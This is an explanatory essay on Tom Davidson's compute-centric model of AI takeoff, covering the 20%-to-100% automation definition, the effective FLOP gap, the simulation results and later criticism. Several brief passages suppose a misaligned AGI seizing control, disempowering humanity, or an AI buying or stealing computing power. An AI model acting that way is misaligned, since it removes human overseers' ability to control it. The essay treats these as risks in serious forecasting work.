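# Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff and its place between Christiano and Yudkowsky

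## Choosing what to measure: the takeoff dispute and Davidson's definition

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being very useful economically to matching, and then surpassing, humans at cognitive work. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about how abrupt that period will be. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) tried to quantify the disagreement by estimating how many years will pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. His model's median answer is about three years. This looks like a compromise between the well-known positions of the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but whether it is one depends on what each of them was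 measuring.

### The dispute

In 2008 Yudkowsky's main opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to speed up the economy gradually. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the debate. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 24 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, with several very strange years before the most extreme ones.

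In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect. (AGI here means one or more AI systems that can together do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) He thinks the history of technology mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also says the disagreement is mostly about what the world will be like just before powerful AGI. He expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by then.

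In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts from what an AI could do with its own intelligence. He calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers. He illustrated the idea with the reactor that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942, where the growth in output depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to. At 1.0006, output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because some of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

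By analogy, if the return on intelligence is below one, self-improvement peters out because each gain takes exponentially more effort. If the return is slightly above one, AI raises economic growth gradually, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If it is far above one, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals computing power without waiting for new chip factories, and its intelligence explodes.

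For the explosive case, Yudkowsky appealed to human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so gains in cognition did not seem to get exponentially harder. He called this version of the argument badly oversimplified, but he made the point more sharply in a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, saying that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" and nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. A small change in design opened up many domains at once, and he thinks AI could run across a similar change.

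In the same exchange he accepted Christiano's test as a fair point of difference, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling. In that case, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will precede it. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

### What "slow" and "fast" run together

The two words cover at least three questions: whether progress is continuous, how many years takeoff lasts, and whether AI noticeably affects the economy before it surpasses people.

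Progress is continuous if it has no jumps, where a jump is a single step worth many years of earlier progress. Whether progress looks continuous depends largely on what is measured. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength. He grants that one can always find something continuous in the history of an invention, but denies that the invention's effects must therefore be smooth.

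A continuous curve can also be steep. A reply beneath the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total happens as AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. The total has also roughly doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff just about qualifies as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do, and AI has added only about 12% to the economy in the previous four years. Christiano's test would class this takeoff as fast, even though the curve has no jumps.

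The labels "slow" and "fast" are even more misleading when people read them as dates. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the forum writer Raemon pointed out that a smooth takeoff may well finish earlier, since early AI helps to build later AI, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the old words for durations, which the research group AI Impacts lists as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Three years would be moderate on that scale, except that Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI that very significantly surpasses humans at about 100% of cognitive tasks), while Davidson starts measuring earlier and stops about where Bostrom starts.

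AI's share of the economy could grow very quickly for years and still be too small to show in the total. Yudkowsky expects this because institutions limit how much faster technology can help. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would change little. Christiano expects enough useful AI to get past such barriers anyway. A forecaster could agree with Christiano that progress will be continuous, agree with Yudkowsky that growth figures will barely move before transformative AI arrives, and expect takeoff to last two years. Neither "slow" nor "fast" adequately describes that combination of views.

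### Davidson's report and the forecast it extends

Davidson measures takeoff speed as a number of years. He announced a draft of his report on 23 January 2023 in a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and presented it in March at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Open Philanthropy published the report on 27 June 2023. Davidson credits many of the core ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman and thanks both Christiano and Yudkowsky for feedback. The research group Epoch AI coded the simulation and built a website where readers can enter their own numbers. Epoch describes the website in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

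The starting point was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra wanted to estimate when "transformative AI", meaning AI that speeds up world economic growth about tenfold, would arrive. She used analogies with biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). Since nobody knows which analogy is right, she spread her probability over several of them and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all the resulting estimates are much too low. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the computation used in the largest training run. In her model, transformative AI arrives when the largest training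 run meets the requirement, and she put the chance of that happening by 2031 at 10%.

Bio Anchors estimates one date, but measuring how long a takeoff lasts requires two. Davidson added a lower requirement, for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and used the time between meeting it and meeting the original requirement as an estimate of takeoff length. He also let the trends in algorithms and chips vary, so that both improve faster as people spend more on research and as AI does part of it.

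### Three candidate measures

To get an answer, someone must first decide which events the two dates mark. Davidson admits that he knows of no very principled way to do this.

Economic growth is the obvious way to measure takeoff. One could count the years it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 30%, or follow Christiano and compare successive doubling times. In the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls takeoff fast if some doubling happens at least four times as quickly as the one before it, and slow if the ratio never exceeds two. For world output, the ratio was between two and three for each doubling from 1100 to 1913 and has been below two since. It may have exceeded four around the beginnings of farming.

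Statisticians already measure output, and it correlates with military power and technological progress, an advantage no other candidate measure shares. But output can fail to track what AI can do. Building a house takes physical materials that no amount of thought can replace, and Davidson expects that going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two. Growth may also accelerate only long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities, an objection the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has raised too.

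One can avoid that delay by counting the tasks that AI can perform. Davidson takes a cognitive task to be any part of a job that the brain does or that a person could do remotely, which includes a plumber's working out what is wrong and what to do about it. He then weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020:

weight of a task = money people earned while doing it ÷ all the money people earned

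A lawyer who spends a quarter of her paid hours drafting contracts therefore adds a quarter of her pay to the weight of drafting. AI counts as able to perform a task only if it can do so "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and workflow changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority.

This measure fits economists' models of automation and directly tracks what AI can do, but nobody can look up the percentage. New tasks that did not exist in 2020 also keep appearing, so the list becomes outdated. The measure also leaves out cost, which worries Davidson less because he estimated that chips with roughly the computing speed of a human brain already rented for about $10 an hour.

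It also ignores how much work AI could do. If one AI system could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, nearly everyone would still be at work. Davidson therefore chose the share of tasks that AI could readily *automate*, which requires enough computing power to replace everybody who does them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. On this definition, AGI can exist some time before full automation becomes possible, because full automation also requires enough chips.

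The share that AI could automate is the most informative of the three measures about what AI systems can do collectively, but it is also the furthest from anything observable. Davidson uses his own growth model to calculate the exact point at which replacing people becomes profitable. He concedes that measures of capability risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality". That is a serious concession, because people could live through the start of a takeoff, as Davidson defines it, and disagree about whether it had started.

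### Why the clock starts at 20%

World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it paid for human labour. AI at the starting point, able to do 20% of that work, could add roughly $10 trillion a year if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. The true figure could be lower, because many tasks have a physical component that software cannot take over, or higher, because AI would be cheaper to run than the people it replaced and so would probably do more of each task. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would have been worth about $500 billion a year, so Davidson judged that AI had not reached 1%.

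Davidson rejected 5% as the starting point because one lucky application, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for most of it and leave the rest of the economy much as before. He rejected 50% because AI might already be transforming the world by then, so the measurement would miss part of the takeoff. These reasons rule out the extremes but do not favour 20% over 15% or 30%, and he calls the choice fairly arbitrary.

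Takeoff lasts longer when Davidson applies the same percentages to tasks in AI research and chip design, because he expects AI to automate those tasks first, so the measured period starts sooner. The end point is less open to choice. Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it had that aim.

### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

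The word "could" in the definition means that Davidson is timing a capabilities takeoff, the growth of what AI is able to do. An impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects on the world, can happen at a different speed. Suppose that AI goes from 20% to 100% in two years, but regulators and cautious managers let it into hospitals, courts and ministries only gradually over the following four decades. The capabilities takeoff is then fast and the impact takeoff slow. The reverse could happen if rules kept AI almost entirely out of the economy while it improved over many years, and then a misaligned AGI (one whose aims conflict with those of the people who built it) seized control and had its impact all at once.

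In his January post Davidson estimated that capabilities takeoff would take about three years. Provided people manage to align AGI, he expected AI to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to actually doing more than 95%. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth, workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and many people will be uneasy about leaving decisions to machines. He expected much shorter delays inside AI research, where there are fewer regulators and no customers to reassure. If AGI is misaligned, he expected impact to outpace capabilities.

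Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably more important than its capabilities, but he forecasts capabilities because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus others about regulation, equipment and the labour of fitting AI into workplaces. That is a reasonable choice, but it means nobody can check the forecast against growth statistics alone. He gave about a 15% chance that, when AI first becomes able to disempower humanity, it will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, excluding its work on AI research. World output would then be less than 3% higher because of AI, even though he expects AI to be capable by that point of more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, of all cognitive tasks.

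## Calculating the years from 20% to 100% automation

Having chosen a start and an end for takeoff, Davidson treats it as a distance to cover and divides by the average speed:

takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ average speed

The distance is the factor by which the effective compute needed to train AGI exceeds that needed to train AI at the 20% mark. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, where the efficiency of 2020 algorithms is set to one. If later algorithms are ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 10²⁵. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Davidson measures the distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

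This way of counting assumes that more computation could achieve anything that better algorithms achieve. Under this assumption, people reach AGI by scaling up and refining current machine learning, without inventing a new kind.

### The distance: the effective FLOP gap

Davidson calls the difference in training compute between 20% and 100% automation the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he found anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. His median estimate for training AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is one OOM above Cotra's median for transformative AI because AGI is harder. Subtracting 4 OOMs gives 10³² FLOP for AI at the 20% mark.

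The gap cannot be wider than the distance between existing AI and AGI. In July 2022 the largest publicly known training run, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 10³⁶ by that gives about 3 × 10¹¹, or 11.5 OOMs. Davidson's summary gives 7.5, an arithmetic error, while *Takeoff speeds report* gives 12. The error matters little because the weakness of AI at the time implies a lower maximum. Davidson thought that even a 300-fold scale-up, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, which leaves at most 9 OOMs.

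Most of the evidence for a wide gap comes from AI itself. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times (2.5 OOMs) as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. From using both, Davidson had the impression that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which suggests a gap of 5 OOMs. He also used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how GPT models' test scores rise with scale, in which the models master the easiest benchmark about 4 OOMs before the hardest. He subtracted one OOM for more efficient training methods and added two because paid work is much more varied than language benchmarks, which again gave 5.

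The gap could be even wider if some tasks need a longer "horizon", meaning a model has to work for longer before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A year has about 30 million seconds, so if one-second horizons are enough to automate some work but AGI needs one-year horizons, training AGI takes at least 7.5 OOMs more compute. Davidson gave this argument little weight because it is debatable whether horizon length is a useful concept.

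Comparing brain sizes gives a much narrower gap. Studies of brain volume suggest that a 10% bigger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so extrapolation gives about 110 points, enough to get from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Davidson guessed that this range would take AI from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, a model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much data, so it takes 100 times as much compute to train, and the gap is 2 OOMs. But people with bigger brains do not get more experience to learn from. If AI could also improve without extra data, the gap would be 1 OOM, and using a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, would halve it again.

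This argument is flawed because it puts intelligence on a single scale. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are nowhere near able to automate all of them. AI might similarly reach 20% automation through unusual strengths that do not help much with the remaining tasks.

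The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests that the gap is narrow after all. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and reorganising a job is so difficult that nobody automates any of it until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the 100 tasks in random order, very little work is automated until it has mastered almost 90, and then most jobs become automatable at about the same time. Davidson's definition strengthens this effect, since AI can "readily" do a task only if the reorganisation would take less than a year.

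*Takeoff speeds report* scores each kind of evidence from 1 to 5. Differences between tasks and the difficulty of partial automation both get 4, human brain size gets 3 and horizon length gets 2. None of this evidence directly measures how much more compute it takes to automate 100% of paid work than 20%, so the best guess of 4 OOMs is a judgement about how far to trust several loose analogies. The guess also depends on how hard AGI is to train. Davidson would guess 2 to 3 OOMs if it took only 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it took 10³⁸ or more.

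### The speed from human spending alone

The effective compute of the largest training run is the money spent on it, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(dollars on training) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithms)

This calculation is exact only for continuously compounded rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity growing at a continuously compounded rate of 40% per year multiplies by e^0.4, or about 1.49, in a year.

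*Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with a gap of 6 OOMs. If spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithms at 40%, effective compute grows at 110%. Six OOMs is a factor of a million, whose natural logarithm is 13.8, and dividing that by 1.1 gives a takeoff of about 13 years. With the trends in Bio Anchors, each component initially grows at about 28% a year. The total is 84%, or 0.36 OOMs a year, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes 11 years.

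Davidson expected faster growth than that. He thought that investors and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential before AI reached the 20% mark, and that spending would then rise much faster. He split dollars on training into the world's total spending on chips and the share of the world's computing power that goes to the largest run, and arrived at these rates:

| Component | Growth a year after wake-up | Main basis |
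|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% | Growth of the chip maker TSMC, wartime munitions output, time needed to build a chip factory |
| Largest run's share of computing power | 75%, until it reaches a cap | A guess informed by growth from 2012 to 2018 |
| FLOP per dollar | About 25% at first | Past returns to chip research |
| Algorithms | 31% | Past returns to AI research |

For the last two rows, he estimated how much progress each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced. For chips, each doubling had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. He expected annual spending on chip research to grow at 17% a year after wake-up, which would eventually make FLOP per dollar grow at more than 80% a year. This would take over a decade, because cumulative spending responds slowly to a change in annual spending.

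The best data on algorithms came from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a given score had halved every 16 months. That implied 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of spending. Following Cotra, Davidson halved this to 1.25, because researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark and would get much less when trying to build something nobody has built before. With research spending growing at 25%, algorithms improve at 31%.

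The four rates add up to 153%. Dividing by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, gives about 0.7 OOMs a year. (Davidson's summary also says the largest run's share triples every year, but that would be a growth rate of 110%, and a rate of 75% is closer to doubling.) The share cannot keep rising for long, because Davidson assumed that one run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing power, and that by 2030 there would be room for only 1 to 2 more OOMs. Without the rising share, the other rates add up to a little over 0.3 OOMs a year. Davidson uses 0.4, presumably because chip research gradually speeds up.

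If the rising share covers one of the 4 OOMs, the other components have to cover three:

3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year ≈ 8 years

A gap of 2 OOMs would take only 2 to 3 years, because the rising share would cover half of it. A very fast takeoff could therefore happen without a sudden breakthrough. A company could buy most of a year's output from a major chip maker and make its next training run 100 times as large as any before it. But if companies have already scaled up their training runs before AI gets to 20%, they have less room for a sudden increase afterwards.

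### What AI adds to the speed

The 8-year estimate assumes that companies build better and better AI but use it only for demonstrations. To include the work AI would do, Davidson adapted a model from the economics of automation, in which output depends on many different tasks and too little work on any one of them limits total output.

If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its earlier level. People leave the automated tasks and spread out over the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour, and AI does at least as much on its own tasks. Output can rise further if AI does far more than that, up to a limit set by the tasks that still need people. A parameter called rho (ρ) measures how strict this limit is:

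1/(1 − x) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The upper limit follows from the production function. If A is AI's output on each automated task and H is people's output on each remaining one, then

total output = [x·A^ρ + (1 − x)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows, so total output cannot exceed (1 − x)^(1/ρ) × H, even with unlimited AI labour. H has also risen by a factor of 1/(1 − x), and multiplying (1 − x)^(1/ρ) by this factor gives the upper limit.

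Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1.25 to about 2 when AI automates 20% of all tasks, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%. The same formula applies to research, with research done per year replacing output. Davidson's own guesses in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* are close to the lower limit. He estimates that AI research goes about 1.3 times as fast once AI has automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%.

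AI that could do every cognitive task would still need equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and the speed of chip research by about 100. The supply of chips for running experiments limits research on algorithms.

The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation that Epoch AI coded, puts all this together. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions of the kind above, for goods and services, chip research and algorithm research. The simulation repeats the same steps for each short period of time:

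1. It multiplies dollars on training, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that into a share of tasks. In the best-guess scenario, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. It also checks that there are enough chips to replace the people who do those tasks, which there usually are.
3. It calculates how much people, AI and equipment together produce, and how much research they do.
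4. It updates the economy, the chips and the algorithms, and starts again.

Better algorithms speed up later progress in two ways. They make the next training run more effective, so AI can take over more tasks, and they let the same chips run more copies of AI on the tasks it has already taken over. Davidson's best guess is that the world will recognize AI's potential, and spending will start to grow faster, once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

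Without automation, the simulation gives a takeoff of about 12 years. The simple calculation gives 8 years because it leaves out some delays, such as the time factories need to replace the existing stock of chips. It also leaves out that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research. Adding automation to the simulation shortens the takeoff from 12 years to about 5.

Most of that help comes well into takeoff. In a simplified version of the model, AI's contribution to the growth of research effort is the share of research tasks it has automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI has to automate about 25% of the tasks in algorithm research before it contributes as much as the 25% growth in human spending. For expanding chip production, the threshold is about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds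 somewhat.

### From one scenario to a range

In the model, going from 20% to 100% automation takes five years if every input equals Davidson's best guess. To see how much his uncertainty about the inputs matters, Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random between his conservative and aggressive values. Some inputs tend to move together. For example, if spending on chip research grows quickly in a run, spending on algorithms probably does too.

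The median takeoff in these runs is about 3 years, and Davidson gives two reasons why it is below 5. First, some combinations of inputs contradict what people could already see. If AGI is fairly easy to train and the gap is wide, AI should already have been automating a noticeable part of the economy. Epoch AI therefore redrew the inputs, apart from the AGI requirement, whenever they implied that existing AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on chips and algorithms. This removed many of the wide gaps, lowering the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about 4 years. The second reason, which accounts for the remaining year, is that AI research may be much easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI may already be doing most of the research that improves it by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

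The table compares the runs reported in *Monte Carlo analysis* with Davidson's own probabilities. All figures are years from 20% to 100% automation. "Research" means cognitive tasks in chip and algorithm research.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, research | Davidson, whole economy | Davidson, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
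| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The takeoff figures leave out the roughly 11% of runs in which full automation does not arrive by 2100. The 90th percentile is more than 15 times the 10th, so "about three years" is the middle of a very wide range. The slowest runs pull the mean up to 5.1 years. The shortest takeoffs mostly combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips. Often, much of AI research is already automated when these takeoffs begin.

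The runs also show that progress can be smooth and still accelerate sharply. Five years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years in the median run. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks.

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results in two ways. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the simulation cannot represent. He put about 6% on a substantial jump around the human level, meaning one equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because companies need time to put AI to work in research, move people to new tasks and gather training data. The two adjustments nearly cancel out at the median but make both very short and very long takeoffs more likely.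 They account for ordinary testing before release, but not for an unusual effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe. Davidson called his probabilities "still massively in flux".

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's measure stops at full automation, but the same reasoning gives an estimate of what comes next. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slowed progress, mainly because enormous numbers of AGIs could do AI research.

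*Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough calculation of the research needed to double the efficiency of algorithms. If 20,000 good researchers do this every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumed that by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling will take 100 times as many, or 4 million researcher-years, because researchers will have already made the easier discoveries.

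Suppose developers trained AGI with 10³² effective FLOP in four months, or about ten million seconds. Their chips perform about 10²⁵ effective operations a second. If running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of those chips can run 100 million AGIs. If each works as fast as a human researcher, they do 4 million researcher-years of work in 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Davidson estimated about a month, though he considered his assumptions conservative.

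Whether later doublings come faster depends on the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last. If it more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms, the same chips can run more than twice as many AGIs, so the next doubling takes less time. Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles 1.25 times per doubling of research, just above this threshold, and he expected returns to fall as research goes on. He still thought it more likely than not that the process would speed up until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude, without any new chips.

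Progress from AGI to superintelligence could be slower if AGIs have to wait for the results of expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If AGI is very easy to train, requiring less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there may also be too few chips to run many copies when it first appears. Davidson still expected superintelligence within a year, which leaves some room for these delays. But a two-week doubling would require AGIs to find and use improvements without retraining a large model each time.

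## Testing the inputs against criticism and events since 2023

To see which inputs the three-year figure depends on most, Davidson moved one at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the rest alone. Davidson ranks the seven that change takeoff time the most:

1. The AGI training requirement.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How well research parallelises, meaning how much faster it goes if twice as many researchers work on it.
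4. How much more efficient algorithms become with each doubling of cumulative research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up research.
7. How far developers can shrink the training run by letting AI think for longer about each problem.

The top two are also the two that Davidson had to estimate from brains, benchmarks and his impressions of GPT-3. The growth of spending, for which he had better data, is not on the list.

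The third input is an exponent, which the playground sets to 0.7 by default. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling them would make research only 7% faster.

In June 2023 Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and looked for playground settings that make the acceleration disappear. Most changes moved the date of AGI but did not change the shape of the curves. Setting the parallelisation exponent close to zero removes the acceleration, because 100 million AI researchers then achieve little more than a few thousand would. Alexander also names a setting called "labor substitution R&D", which he thinks is ρ, and says that values near zero make bottlenecks dominate. In Davidson's formula, however, bottlenecks weaken as ρ rises from negative values towards zero. The "conservative"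 preset also removed the acceleration, even after Alexander put both settings back to normal, and he could not tell why. He thinks only unrealistic values would prevent an explosion, but he admits that no real economy has ever had 100 million disembodied researchers.

### If AGI is easier to train

Davidson knew that his median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP was higher than some other people's, so he reran the simulation with a median of about 10³¹. The dates below are the years in which AI can first readily automate all cognitive tasks.

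| Percentile | Date, median 10³⁶ | Date, median 10³¹ | Takeoff, median 10³⁶ | Takeoff, median 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

In this model, evidence that AGI is easier to build therefore also shortens takeoff. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It means takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so companies can increase that share quickly.

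For a given AGI requirement, widening the gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI forward, because AI that can help with research arrives sooner. If useful AI appears earlier than Davidson expected, takeoff could be shorter or longer. It will be shorter if AGI is also easier than he thought, but longer if only the first 20% of tasks are easier.

Even with the original requirement, the median date of 2043 is ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AGI arrives about six years sooner because early AI helps and about two years sooner because training budgets grow faster, though some other changes delay it. Letting AI think for longer could bring AGI forward by about five more years. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times as large.

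Alexander was suspicious of the 2043 date because it was so close to what people already believed. A forecaster with dozens of adjustable inputs can keep revising them until the answer seems reasonable, even without meaning to cheat. Alexander was less worried about the takeoff figure, since there was no conventional wisdom about it.

### What the simulation leaves out

Davidson's equation has no term for data, and he accepts that this is a gap. Machine-written text is filling the web, publishers are withdrawing their work or suing over its use, and experts have never written down much of what they know. Davidson says takeoff will be slower than he calculated if good data takes a long time to gather, and faster if it does not.

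Developers have since found a partial way around the shortage. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that progress on three sped up at about the time developers began using much more RL and letting models reason at length before answering. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on that kind of setting. If AI improves quickly only where developers can build good practice tasks, it may become able to do 20% of cognitive work early but take a long time to become able to do the rest.

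The simulation also assumes that organisations put each new AI to work immediately and that the people it replaces move to other tasks at once. Delays would postpone AGI by reducing how much early AI helps research. But they could also shorten takeoff if they are longer for weak AI than for strong AI. Davidson expected little delay inside AI companies, and he seems to have been right. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says its model Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code.

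The same article reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow part of a process limits what you gain by speeding up the rest. If review takes a tenth of the time a project needs, writing the code instantly makes the project at most ten times as fast. Davidson's model allows for such bottlenecks through ρ, but he bases his value of −0.5 on evidence from other parts of the economy, which he considers only weakly relevant.

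Slow economic growth would matter less. Companies may well replace people with AI that is cheaper but slightly worse, and output would then rise by less than the model implies. But in the simulation, faster economic growth adds little to training budgets. If world growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, training budgets grow four percentage points faster, whereas the rising share of chips devoted to the largest run adds more than 70 points. A war over Taiwan, which the model does not include, would do more damage because it could cut off chips from TSMC.

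I find it harder to dismiss the objection to the growth theory itself.

Davidson uses a "semi-endogenous" growth model, in which each improvement takes more research than the last, so progress keeps its pace only if research effort keeps growing. He fitted this relationship to a period when people did the research and effort grew by perhaps 20% a year, then applied it to a future in which AI could multiply effort many times. He calls his estimate of past spending on algorithm research "shaky". Computing power for experiments also grew throughout that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from researchers and how much from chips. Davidson lists the possibility that better algorithms depend on better hardware among the best arguments for a slow takeoff.

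Another argument on that list is that AI took decades to cross the human range of ability in chess, Go and checkers, so it may not get through most paid work in under ten years. Davidson replies that the range among paid players is much narrower than the range that includes amateurs, that investment in game-playing AI grew more slowly, and that those programs did not help to build their successors. He still considers the question very important and unresolved.

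### Spending and algorithms since 2023

In the simulation, spending speeds up at a single moment, the wake-up, which Alexander understood Davidson to place around 2034. By June 2023 Alexander thought this "way too conservative", although he did not think investment was close to a wartime footing. He also noted that the single date is a modelling convenience and that the real wake-up is gradual. By 2026 OpenAI and its partners were building a data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, designed to draw about a gigawatt of power.

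An early wake-up makes AGI arrive sooner, but it may make takeoff longer, because companies that scale up their training runs before the 20% mark have less room to scale them further afterwards.

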